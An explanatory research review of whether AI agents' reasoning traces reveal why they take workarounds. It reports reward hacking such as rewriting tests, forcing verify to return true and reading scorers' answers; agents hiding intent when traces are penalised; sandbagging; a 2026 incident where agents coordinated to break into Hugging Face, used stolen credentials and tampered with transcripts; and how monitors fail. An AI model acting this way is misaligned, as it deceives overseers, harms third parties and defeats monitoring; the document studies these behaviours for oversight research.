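# Agents' stated reasons as evidence of why they take workarounds

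## What a reasoning trace is and what a stated reason could show

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code, step by step, until it treats its assigned task as done. Many agents write text for themselves before they answer or act, which is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. When an agent breaks a rule, its trace often contains a reason for doing so, and people who investigate the breach start there. It is harder to tell how much that reason explains, because an agent can write a reason that did not cause its action.

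Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a function so that a project's tests pass. It edits the function, but one test still fails. It writes in its trace that it will make the test pass anyway, then opens the test file and replaces the check with a line that always succeeds. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes similar real cases, including an agent that wrote out a way to skip every test and then added it to the code.

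The rewritten test is a workaround, meaning a step that gets a task finished or passed by a route the task-setter forbade or did not intend. It is also reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a flawed test or reward without doing the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists coding forms of reward hacking that include overwriting unit tests, deleting assertions and patching the function that computes the score. Some workarounds are not reward hacks, such as when an agent borrows a colleague's password to finish a job that nobody grades.

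### Where the trace comes from

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a model that writes out intermediate results can build on them. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this text should be informative, which they call necessity and propensity. Necessity applies to long reasoning. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written tokens, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. Propensity is the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Replacing one check in a test file takes hardly any reasoning, so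 if the agent in the example announces the edit first, it is probably because of propensity, and the next agent may not do the same.

Nor does the usual training guarantee that the text is true. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and fixed rules scored them, with one reward for a correct answer (for code, passing predefined test cases) and an equally weighted one for using the tags. With $r_i$ for the reward of output $i$, the training algorithm computed an "advantage":

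$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

It then made outputs with a positive advantage likelier and outputs with a negative one rarer, reasoning and answer together.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. All 16 use the tags, so that reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives each pass an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the model can also edit the tests, one of the four passes might come from a rewritten check. That attempt would get the same +1.73 as the other three, and training would make every sentence in its trace more likely, whether true or false. This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the result, however the model reached it.

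Leaving the trace unrewarded also has an advantage. Korbak and colleagues point out that a trace not rewarded for looking good can hold things that training penalises in final answers, such as an intent to misbehave. DeepSeek's finished model fits this description less well, because its training also rewarded traces for keeping to one language, and a safety model scored the reasoning along with the answer. Neither reward depended on whether the trace matched what the network had computed.

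Few people outside the company that makes a leading commercial model read its trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of material: the network's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user finally sees. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary, for example, may drop the raw text's hedges and reversals, which makes the text look more coherent than it was. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, says that a different model writes the summary, that no setting returns the raw text, and that newer models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company makes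 the raw trace available for its downloadable gpt-oss models but not for the models it hosts.

The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 openly available models and searched their output by keyword for any acknowledgment of the hint. The search found one in about 87.5% of the thinking text and about 28.6% of the answer text. Keyword search is crude, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, but the gap between thinking and answer text is about 59 points. A company's investigators and outside readers may therefore disagree about the reason an agent gave because they have read different texts.

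### Six candidate motives

The reason that an agent gives in its trace is its stated rationale. Its motive is whatever in the model or its situation the act depends on, such that changing it would change the act. This definition requires no feelings and no awareness. It does mean that each candidate motive comes with a prediction, and at least six candidates fit the rewritten test:

- Finishing the task. The agent has a disposition to bring assigned work to an end, and the failing test is in the way (the hypothesis of a task-completion drive). If it could close the job by reporting the failure, it should leave the test alone.
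- Getting the score. The agent edits the test because a pass earns reward. Tell it that a hidden set of tests will decide, and editing the visible one gains it nothing.
- Believing that the step is allowed. The agent has understood the instruction and takes it to leave test files open to editing, perhaps because the check looks out of date. A plain prohibition should stop it.
- Misreading an instruction. "Make the tests pass" can sound like a request about the tests, and in a long session an agent can lose track of an earlier warning. Here a clear restatement should be enough.
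- A trained habit with no aim represented. Editing tests paid off in training, and now a failing test sets the edit off, though nothing in the network stands for a goal. New wording or different stakes should matter little, and resemblance to the training tasks a lot.
- A further goal. The agent needs the pass for something beyond the task, for instance to get flawed code into a product. Cut the link between the pass and that goal, and the edit should disappear.

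An agent can have several of these motives at once. If it would rewrite the check to get the score and would also do so just to be finished, removing either motive alone won't change its behavior. A test that removes one motive and finds no change therefore doesn't rule that motive out.

The agent's sentence narrows the list of explanations a little. "Anyway" suggests that the agent had registered some difference between this edit and the repair the user wanted. That is evidence against a misreading and, more weakly, against a sincere belief that the edit was allowed. It doesn't show whether the agent was trying to finish the task or to score well, since making the test pass achieves both. The agent could also have produced both the sentence and the edit out of habit.

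*AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misbehaviour by agents, makes this kind of reading systematic. It applies four yes-or-no questions to each trace: whether the agent is aware of the threat in the scenario, is aware of an opportunity to misbehave, recognises that taking it would be inappropriate, and explicitly justifies its choice. An agent that calls the edit improper and then defends it has not misread anything. But the answers describe only what the agent wrote, and an agent can write a justification that played no part in its choice.

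Without a trace, it is even harder to tell why an agent acted. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or failed to recall the instructions. The study's classifier is instructed to assume mundane error when in doubt. That seems a sensible default, but a convention about the burden of proof is not evidence about the particular agent. Under the checklist in *Position* (2026), a paper on human-like descriptions of AI misconduct, researchers list two to five rival explanations, such as instruction-following, role-play or confusion, and use the language of intent only for claims with causal evidence. To get that evidence, experimenters have to change one thing and hold the rest constant. *The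 Troy Moment* (2026), for example, keeps an impossible task fixed and varies the instructions and threats around it.

### How the reason can relate to the act

We can know the candidates without knowing what the written sentence contributed. The sentence may have caused the edit, meaning that the agent hadn't decided what to do until it wrote its plan, and its later steps followed from that text. If so, when we delete the sentence and run the agent many times from that point, it should mostly go back to repairing the function.

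Alternatively, the sentence announcing the edit may accompany it without causing it. Something earlier in the run, such as a third failure in a row, could produce both, and the agent would then make the edit even if the sentence were deleted. The announcement would still be accurate, and a reader could use it to predict the edit. An agent that follows its plan can leave exactly the same transcript as one that merely announces a plan.

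Suppose the agent adds that the test is outdated. If it had already decided on the edit, this reason is a post-hoc rationale. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic example. A model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt falsely states that these add up to 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and present it as the result of its own calculation. In the agent's case, the test may really be outdated, but that would not be why the agent edited it. The remark can still affect what the agent does next, because later steps can build on what is already in the trace. For example, the agent may go on to delete neighbouring tests because they are "outdated" too.

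A trace can also contain no reason at all. For example, an agent might discuss the function and weigh two possible repairs, then replace the check without saying why. Other traces give only part of a reason, as arguably happens in the opening example. "I will make the test pass anyway" is closer to a plan than a reason, because it gives the immediate purpose of the edit but not why the agent would break the check to get a pass.

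### Faithful, plausible and monitorable traces

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reports the factors that determined the answer or act. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish "faithfulness", which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to humans. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If an agent changes a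 test and says "The test is outdated", the reason is very plausible because human programmers often change tests for it, but that is not evidence of why the agent did.

Since every explanation leaves something out, they want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues likewise do not expect a trace to report every computation, but they require that the stated steps make a difference to the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on them, and that the trace discloses all the critical causes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by prediction. A predictor sees a model's answer and trace for one input, then guesses the model's answer to a similar, altered input. Faithfulness is measured by how much more accurate the guesses are with the trace than without it. Applied to agents, this is close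 to asking about motive, because it tests whether the trace helps predict what the agent would have done if the score had been hidden or if it had been allowed to report failure.

Monitorability, a less demanding property, is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a given behaviour, whether or not the trace is fully faithful. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the research organisation METR, gives an example in which a model receives a maths problem that is too hard for it, along with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Its story about the source of the numbers is false, but a reader can still see that it never solved the problem. In METR's actual experiments, a second model read the problem, trace and output without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3%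 of the cases where a clue was used and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue. METR had prompted the models to use the clues reliably, which it acknowledges may have made them mention clues unusually often.

A detector can identify when a model was swayed without reading its reasoning trace. Li and colleagues told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and a monitor then separated swayed from unswayed cases without error. There were only 22 cases, and a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. The expert was mentioned in 73% of the traces. It is unclear whether those mentions describe how the endorsement affected the model, because seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for it inside the network failed.

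A monitor can also fail because of its own limitations, rather than a flaw in the trace. In a second study by the same researchers, a jury of models graded another model's analyses of security flaws. The jury could see the code, the trace, the answer and a reference solution, but it gave the exact grade only 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. It would be a mistake to blame the traces for this, though there is also little evidence that they were faithful. Suppressing an internal signal associated with one stated step changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11.

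If the agent with the failing test writes "make the test pass anyway" in its reasoning trace, a monitor can flag the edit from those words alone. Preventing similar edits requires knowing why the agent made this one, because a clearer instruction would correct a misreading but would probably do very little to change a habit.

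## Agents that write down a plan to beat the tests

Coding agents often write down a workaround before they take it. The first large body of such statements appeared in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, which described what one of OpenAI's models wrote during its training. The model belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini, two early reasoning models, and OpenAI had no more advanced model at the time. In each task, the model received a small code repository and instructions to implement something so that every unit test (a short program that checks one piece of the code) passed. It alternated between writing reasoning, viewing files and editing them.

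In one run, the agent noticed that the tests only checked a certain function. It wrote that a genuine solution would be "Hard", but that it could "fudge" the problem by making a function named verify always return true. OpenAI adds in its post about the study that the agents were often blunt enough to write "Let's hack".

In these remarks, the agent writes about the tests, the difficulty of the real work and the trick, but not about reward or training. It may still have been seeking reward, since training can reinforce a trick that earns reward even if the agent never mentions it.

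Baker and colleagues explain why they expect the text and the act to go together. Their agent can either hack the tests or write a real fix. If it has already written "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests", a hack is the more natural continuation:

$$p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\text{hack} \mid \text{CoT}) > p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\text{genuine fix} \mid \text{CoT})$$

Here CoT is the chain of thought so far, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the probability that the language model gives to what comes next. This seems right, and it is enough to make the sentence a useful warning. It isn't enough to show that the sentence did anything. For that, the hack has to be likelier with the sentence than without it:

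$$p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\text{hack} \mid \text{CoT}) > p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\text{hack} \mid \text{CoT without the sentence})$$

Suppose the probability of a hack is 0.8 after the sentence and still 0.8 if we delete it, because the agent has already seen how little the tests check. The first inequality holds, since the probability of a genuine fix is at most 0.2, but the second fails. Baker and colleagues went on to measure how well a reader can spot hacks with the help of traces, which doesn't depend on the second inequality.

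### A monitor with and without the trace

The researchers set up two monitors, both GPT-4o prompted to look for signs of hacking. One saw the agent's actions and final outputs, and the other also saw the reasoning trace. To score the monitors, the researchers needed hacks they could identify without using either one. They used two that appeared during training. In one, the agent made the program exit before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that caused the tests to be skipped. Both hacks spread to nearly every training environment, and a simple text search could find them afterwards.

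The monitor with the trace caught 95% of these hacks, compared with 60% for the monitor with only the actions. The gap was widest for the early exit (93% against 40%) and smaller for the skipped tests (97% against 80%). The trace did not make the monitor more precise. About 77% of its flags matched the text search, compared with 81% for the other monitor, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a flag on a different, real hack counts as a false alarm.

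Other hacks worked only on particular tasks. The agent wrote stubs in place of real functions where the tests were thin, decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, and read the expected values out of test files. The monitor found these too, but the collection may not be representative, because researchers who find hacks by reading traces will mostly find agents that announce their hacks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor may miss many hacks, though they say their own staff had come across few such cases.

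The 95% figure avoids most of this problem, because the text search didn't depend on what the agent had written about its plan. But the better monitor also saw the agent's actions, so the figure isn't the share of hacks that the agent admitted to. A second setup comes closer to measuring that share. The researchers trained a weaker agent in environments where it could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This time the monitor read only the reasoning, and its recall was near 100% late in training, so the agent almost always wrote something that revealed its cheating. But an agent that lost reward for such statements learned to leave them out and kept cheating.

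### Finished models, and instructions not to cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, reports similar behaviour in a finished model, OpenAI's o3, on software development and AI research tasks, so statements like those above may not be a quirk of one training run. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. In a code comment, o3 wrote that if the reference answer was visible, "we simply return it". In another task, o3 changed what "equal" meant so that the scorer's comparison always succeeded, and wrote that this would "avoid the expensive computation entirely".

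Both of these explanations come from o3's output, because outsiders could not see its raw reasoning. To check whether the output matched the reasoning, METR wrote a classifier and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 past queries, then shared the 15 cases that scored highest and 10 random others. In the traces METR examined, the reasoning was terse and often ungrammatical but very similar to what o3 had described in its output. The sample is small, but it is some evidence that o3's explanations to users reflected its raw reasoning.

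The rate of hacking varied widely with the task. METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST task suite and more than 43 times as often on another suite, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR guesses that RE-Bench made hacking easier, and perhaps primed the model for it, by letting it see the whole scoring function. RE-Bench's tasks may also be harder.

METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention. For the graphics task, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. For some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were in line with what users wanted, so we can't assume that every hack comes with an awareness that it goes against the user's intention.

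METR appended different instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. If o3 had believed that the hack was allowed, or had misread what the user wanted, these instructions should have reduced the rate a lot. This is better evidence against those two explanations than anything o3 wrote, because METR changed only the instructions and counted how often o3 planned a hack. But METR notes that a model may treat such a task as a game in which unusual solutions are part of the challenge, and that the scientific setting was somewhat contrived, in a way o3 could probably recognise.

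METR also observed behavior that looks more like habit. In a task about programming contests, the agent often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training may have instilled it. METR also points out that the models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so if they are acting for reward, that reward existed only elsewhere.

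### Tasks with no honest solution

It is often unclear whether an agent has found a clever solution or cheated. Experimenters can remove much of this ambiguity by setting tests that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench*, a coding benchmark, uses tests that contradict the written specification. An agent that implements the specification fails, so any pass shows, without anyone reading a trace, that the agent departed from it. But a pass doesn't show why the agent did so. It might sincerely have taken the tests as the better guide to what the user wants, so it helps to look at what agents write in such cases.

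An experiment from a Harvard course made the task impossible in a simpler way. Agents had to sort lists of up to 10,000 numbers in Python within a time limit, which the experimenters could make too short for any legitimate program to meet. Four models each faced 24 scenarios, which varied the time limit (four settings), the threat (shutdown and replacement, loss of autonomy, or none), and whether changing the tests was explicitly banned. No model cheated when the task was feasible. In the 12 scenarios with an impossible limit, GPT-5 mini cheated in all of them, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick in two.

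The agents described their hacks quite differently. Gemini acknowledged that 9 of its 10 hacks were dishonest, Claude 8 of 10, and GPT-5 mini 7 of 12. Llama never admitted to cheating. In one run, Gemini called its trick deceptive, then added that the prompt encouraged creativity. GPT-5 mini reasoned elsewhere that it was forbidden only to modify the tests, so it could compute the answers in advance. Llama wrote that the time limit was unrealistic and raised the limit, much as a programmer would fix a bug.

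The experiment is too small to show whether these are different motives or different ways of talking, because each model had only one run per scenario. Its first prompts also encouraged hacking by telling the agents to consider all possibilities and threatening them with shutdown. Some agents then wrote that their survival was at stake, but they may only have been repeating the prompt. When the experimenters used calmer wording and added a stricter ban as a further variant, Claude's hacks fell from 10 in 24 runs to 1 in 36. Gemini still hacked 10 times, and Llama's count rose from 2 to 5. The shutdown threat was still among the conditions, so Claude's drop may suggest that its remarks about survival did not describe a standing motive. This evidence is weak, though, because several things changed at once.

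### What the trace adds to the code

Results from MALT, a METR dataset of 10,919 agent runs, complicate the evidence so far that reasoning traces are very useful for catching this behaviour. The dataset includes 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, and METR used it to test how well models can pick out the bad runs. The best monitor scored 0.96 for reward hacking, where 1 means ranking every bad run above every benign one and 0.5 is guessing. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitor caught 87% of the hacks. Hiding the reasoning traces from the monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, but it made them worse at detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

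METR's explanation is that a hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's output, usually in its code, while an agent that holds back may leave no sign of it there. However, only a few of the reward hacking runs had visible traces, so the comparison is weak.

Differences in the monitors and the hacks may explain why OpenAI saw a jump from 60% to 95%. OpenAI used GPT-4o, while the best monitor on MALT was GPT-5, which is much better at programming and may need less help to understand a piece of code. A program that quits early can also look like ordinary code to a monitor that lacks information about how the tests run, but code that replaces the scorer is hard to mistake for anything else. A trace probably helps most when the action is ambiguous or the monitor is weak.

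The sorting experiment supports the same conclusion. A monitor that saw only Claude's code often missed the changed time limits, because raising an absurd limit looks like a bug fix. When the monitor could also see the reasoning, it caught them. But it also flagged an agent that had considered computing the answers in advance and then submitted an ordinary sort. So reasoning traces are mostly evidence of why an agent made an edit, and the files are better evidence of whether it made the edit at all.

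A monitor can also miss an intention that the agent has written down. In one MALT run, the agent made the clock run slow for the scorer and wrote a comment about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and praised its valid optimisations.

For MALT, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks because it had found no natural examples of the worst kinds of sandbagging. The model kept mentioning the instruction in its traces, which would have made detection too easy, so METR had a second model edit those mentions out. "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The actions and the rest of the trace stayed the same. Someone reading the edited trace would correctly conclude that the sabotage was deliberate but would misunderstand the reason for it, because the agent was following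 instructions. Most traces aren't edited this way, but the example shows that changing a few words can completely change an agent's apparent motive.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest case of 2026 gave investigators far more of this material. In July OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, other routes would not count. The ExploitGym team estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task.

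OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined around 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and most or all of the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

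The traces suggest that many agents wanted data at Hugging Face because they hoped it would show how they would be scored, although their actions alone could easily be read as an attempt to get the answers to their tasks. These agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer. They had already worked out the flags by an unintended method, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not using any such check, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had. It would be difficult to make sense of the attack without knowing about this false belief, which the agents wrote down.

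To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI "analysis agents" label the reasons in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the peak hour of July 11. Each transcript could get several labels.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its source code or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
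| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

These add up to 367 labels, or between three and four per agent. When the analysis agent had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators say these two reasons are often hard to tell apart. They also found many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help, and joined in the general hope of finding something interesting to share.

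Helping peers comes last in the table, but Wijk and colleagues have other evidence for describing a general inclination to help other agents as one of the reasons for joining. Agents posted discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in order to get information for the rest. One agent with a very large budget left wrote that its own "utility" was "maybe already near zero" and that a sacrifice was rational. An agent that cared only about its own score might also volunteer if it believed the scorer was certain to reject it anyway, and several of the volunteers believed this. Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because the risk to its own task was too high for so small a benefit. The agents seem to have had a mixture of aims, with their own results still mattering a good deal.

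It is also unclear whether "helping peers" was an aim at all. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Once they reached the board, they also received requests and assignments that they may have treated as instructions. An agent that writes about altruism could be cooperating out of trained habit, or following what it believes are instructions.

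### Knowing that it was out of scope

The agents' writing is clearer about whether they had permission. Wijk and colleagues ran classifiers over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often recognised the behaviour as unintended. They found no agent that concluded attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another asked itself whether a powerful step was ethical and in scope.

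This recognition rarely changed what the agents did, but in a few transcripts a written objection went along with a change of course. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another refrained from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when another agent vetoed this as social engineering.

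None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. One of them wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided that this wasn't its task. That is a strangely narrow view of the task, given that hundreds of agents in the same environment were breaking into another company to complete theirs. The remark is consistent with an agent that attends only to what helps it finish its assigned work, but a single remark is weak evidence.

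At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and around 7% managed it on a small scale. This raises the question of whether their reasoning can be trusted. The agents wanted to change the record of their actions but showed no apparent interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, so the agents had never learned to worry about who reads them. If so, the reasoning is probably more candid than the rest of the record, though it can still be wrong about what drove the agent.

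### How much the investigation can bear

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did most of the reading and is therefore the main source for why the attackers joined. Wijk and colleagues report that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were. They could not rule out that Sol had lied, and they had no time to inspect the table of reasons carefully. The figure of 97 is lopsided enough that a fair number of errors would not change the overall finding, but the difference between 21 and 25 is too small to interpret.

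Outside readers see even less of the reasoning. OpenAI allowed the public report to quote 30 excerpts verbatim. The others are paraphrased, and some of the paraphrases are marked where the investigators weren't sure what the agent had meant. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

A more basic limit is that nobody could run the main model again. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could therefore count the reasons agents wrote, but could not remove one and see whether the agent still joined. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

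A few unplanned events resemble such a test. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it was supposed to break into. It sent other agents to look for a link, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if that hope had been driving it. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

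One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then gave its reasons for carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it." It recognized the shortcut as a shortcut, so we can more or less rule out that it misread the task or thought it had permission. But the second remark only describes the agent's situation. An agent that wanted the score, one disposed to get its task done, or one trained to go along with other agents could have written it. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to test the same agent with a solvable task, with an empty message board, and with an accepted way to report that the task is broken, and see which of these changes stops it from exploiting Hugging Face.

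## Workarounds the trace never mentions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote at length about their reasons. Other agents take a workaround and write nothing about it, or give a justification that leaves out whatever influenced them. These omissions are hard to study in real incidents because investigators usually have no record of the reason outside the trace. So researchers plant an influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it.

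### The hint test

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option and count how many of those traces mention the hint. If the hint caused the switch, it fits the definition of a motive, since the model would have answered differently without it.

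Some answers would have switched anyway, because a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way twice. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option, and 60 move to one of the two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Those 60 moves are presumably chance. If chance moves spread evenly over the three available options, each option receives about 30 of them, so about 30 of the 200 moves to the hinted option would have happened without the hint. Say that 51 traces mention the hint. The uncorrected rate is 51 out of 200, or 25.5%. The corrected rate, if all 51 mentions come from cases where the hint really mattered, is:

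$$\frac{51}{200 - 60/2} = \frac{51}{170} = 30\%$$

The assumption that chance moves spread evenly can be badly wrong. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without any hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Chance moves therefore tend to land on the correct answer, and they get counted as effects of a hint that points there. If 80 of the 200 moves in the example happened by chance, the rate would be 51 out of 120, or 42.5%. This correction alone may account for a ten-point gap between two hint studies.

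The test also discards most of its data, because it excludes cases where the model's answer didn't change. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76% of cases, and many models failed to mention the cue in those cases too. Models evidently leave out cues that had no effect on them, so an omission alone is not a sign of concealment.

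The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the model's own earlier answer, grading code that revealed the answer, and a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Young, who later repeated the test on other models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than traces that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

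In a separate experiment that is closer to reward hacking, Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but, by Young's account, mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), they often made up false justifications for the wrong answer instead. Penalising a model for what it writes in its trace can also lead to such omissions, but this experiment used no such penalty. Chen and colleagues concluded, according to Šekrst's summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), that reading traces can flag undesired behaviour but can't rule it out.

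### Newer models, and what their answers leave out

Young tested 12 openly available models and found generally higher rates than these. He used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. The share of hint-driven answers whose traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the hint least often when it was their own earlier answer (35.5%) and next least often when it was an expert's opinion (53.9%).

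Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then used his keyword search to break down the gap between traces and final answers, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The gap between trace and answer depends heavily on the model, and also on the hint. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a hint-related word, although 93% of its traces did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint appeared only in the trace in 19.6% of cases. Hint-related words appeared only in the trace in 62.7% of cases when the hint involved unauthorised access, compared with 38.7% when it was the professor's opinion.

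The 11.8% rate of complete silence in the last row may be too low, because Young's search terms include "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in a long trace for reasons unrelated to the hint. Paraphrases that the search misses would make it too high. A trace can also mention the hint without acknowledging its influence. In the professor cases, a model can easily name the professor and then claim to have reached the professor's answer independently, and the keyword search would count that trace as open about the hint even though its stated rationale is wrong. About 97% of traces from these cases contain one of the keywords, but a judge model that read whole transcripts in Young's other study found an acknowledgment in only 53.9%. The two methods differ in other ways, though, and the classifiers agreed with each other barely more than chance on this kind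 of hint.

Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a model mentions a hint mainly when it has to resolve a conflict between the hint and its own working. If agents behave similarly, a shortcut that works would be the least likely to appear in the trace. This is a guess based on puzzles, and nobody has shown it for coding agents.

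### A hint can shape the reasoning without being named

The main objection in Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) is that a trace may carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The paper appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, and its title is a reply to the July 2025 version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* by Barez and colleagues (2025). Zaman and Srivastava first ran the hint test on three small models and got the usual poor result, with at least 80% of hint-driven traces not mentioning the hint. They then examined what effect those traces had.

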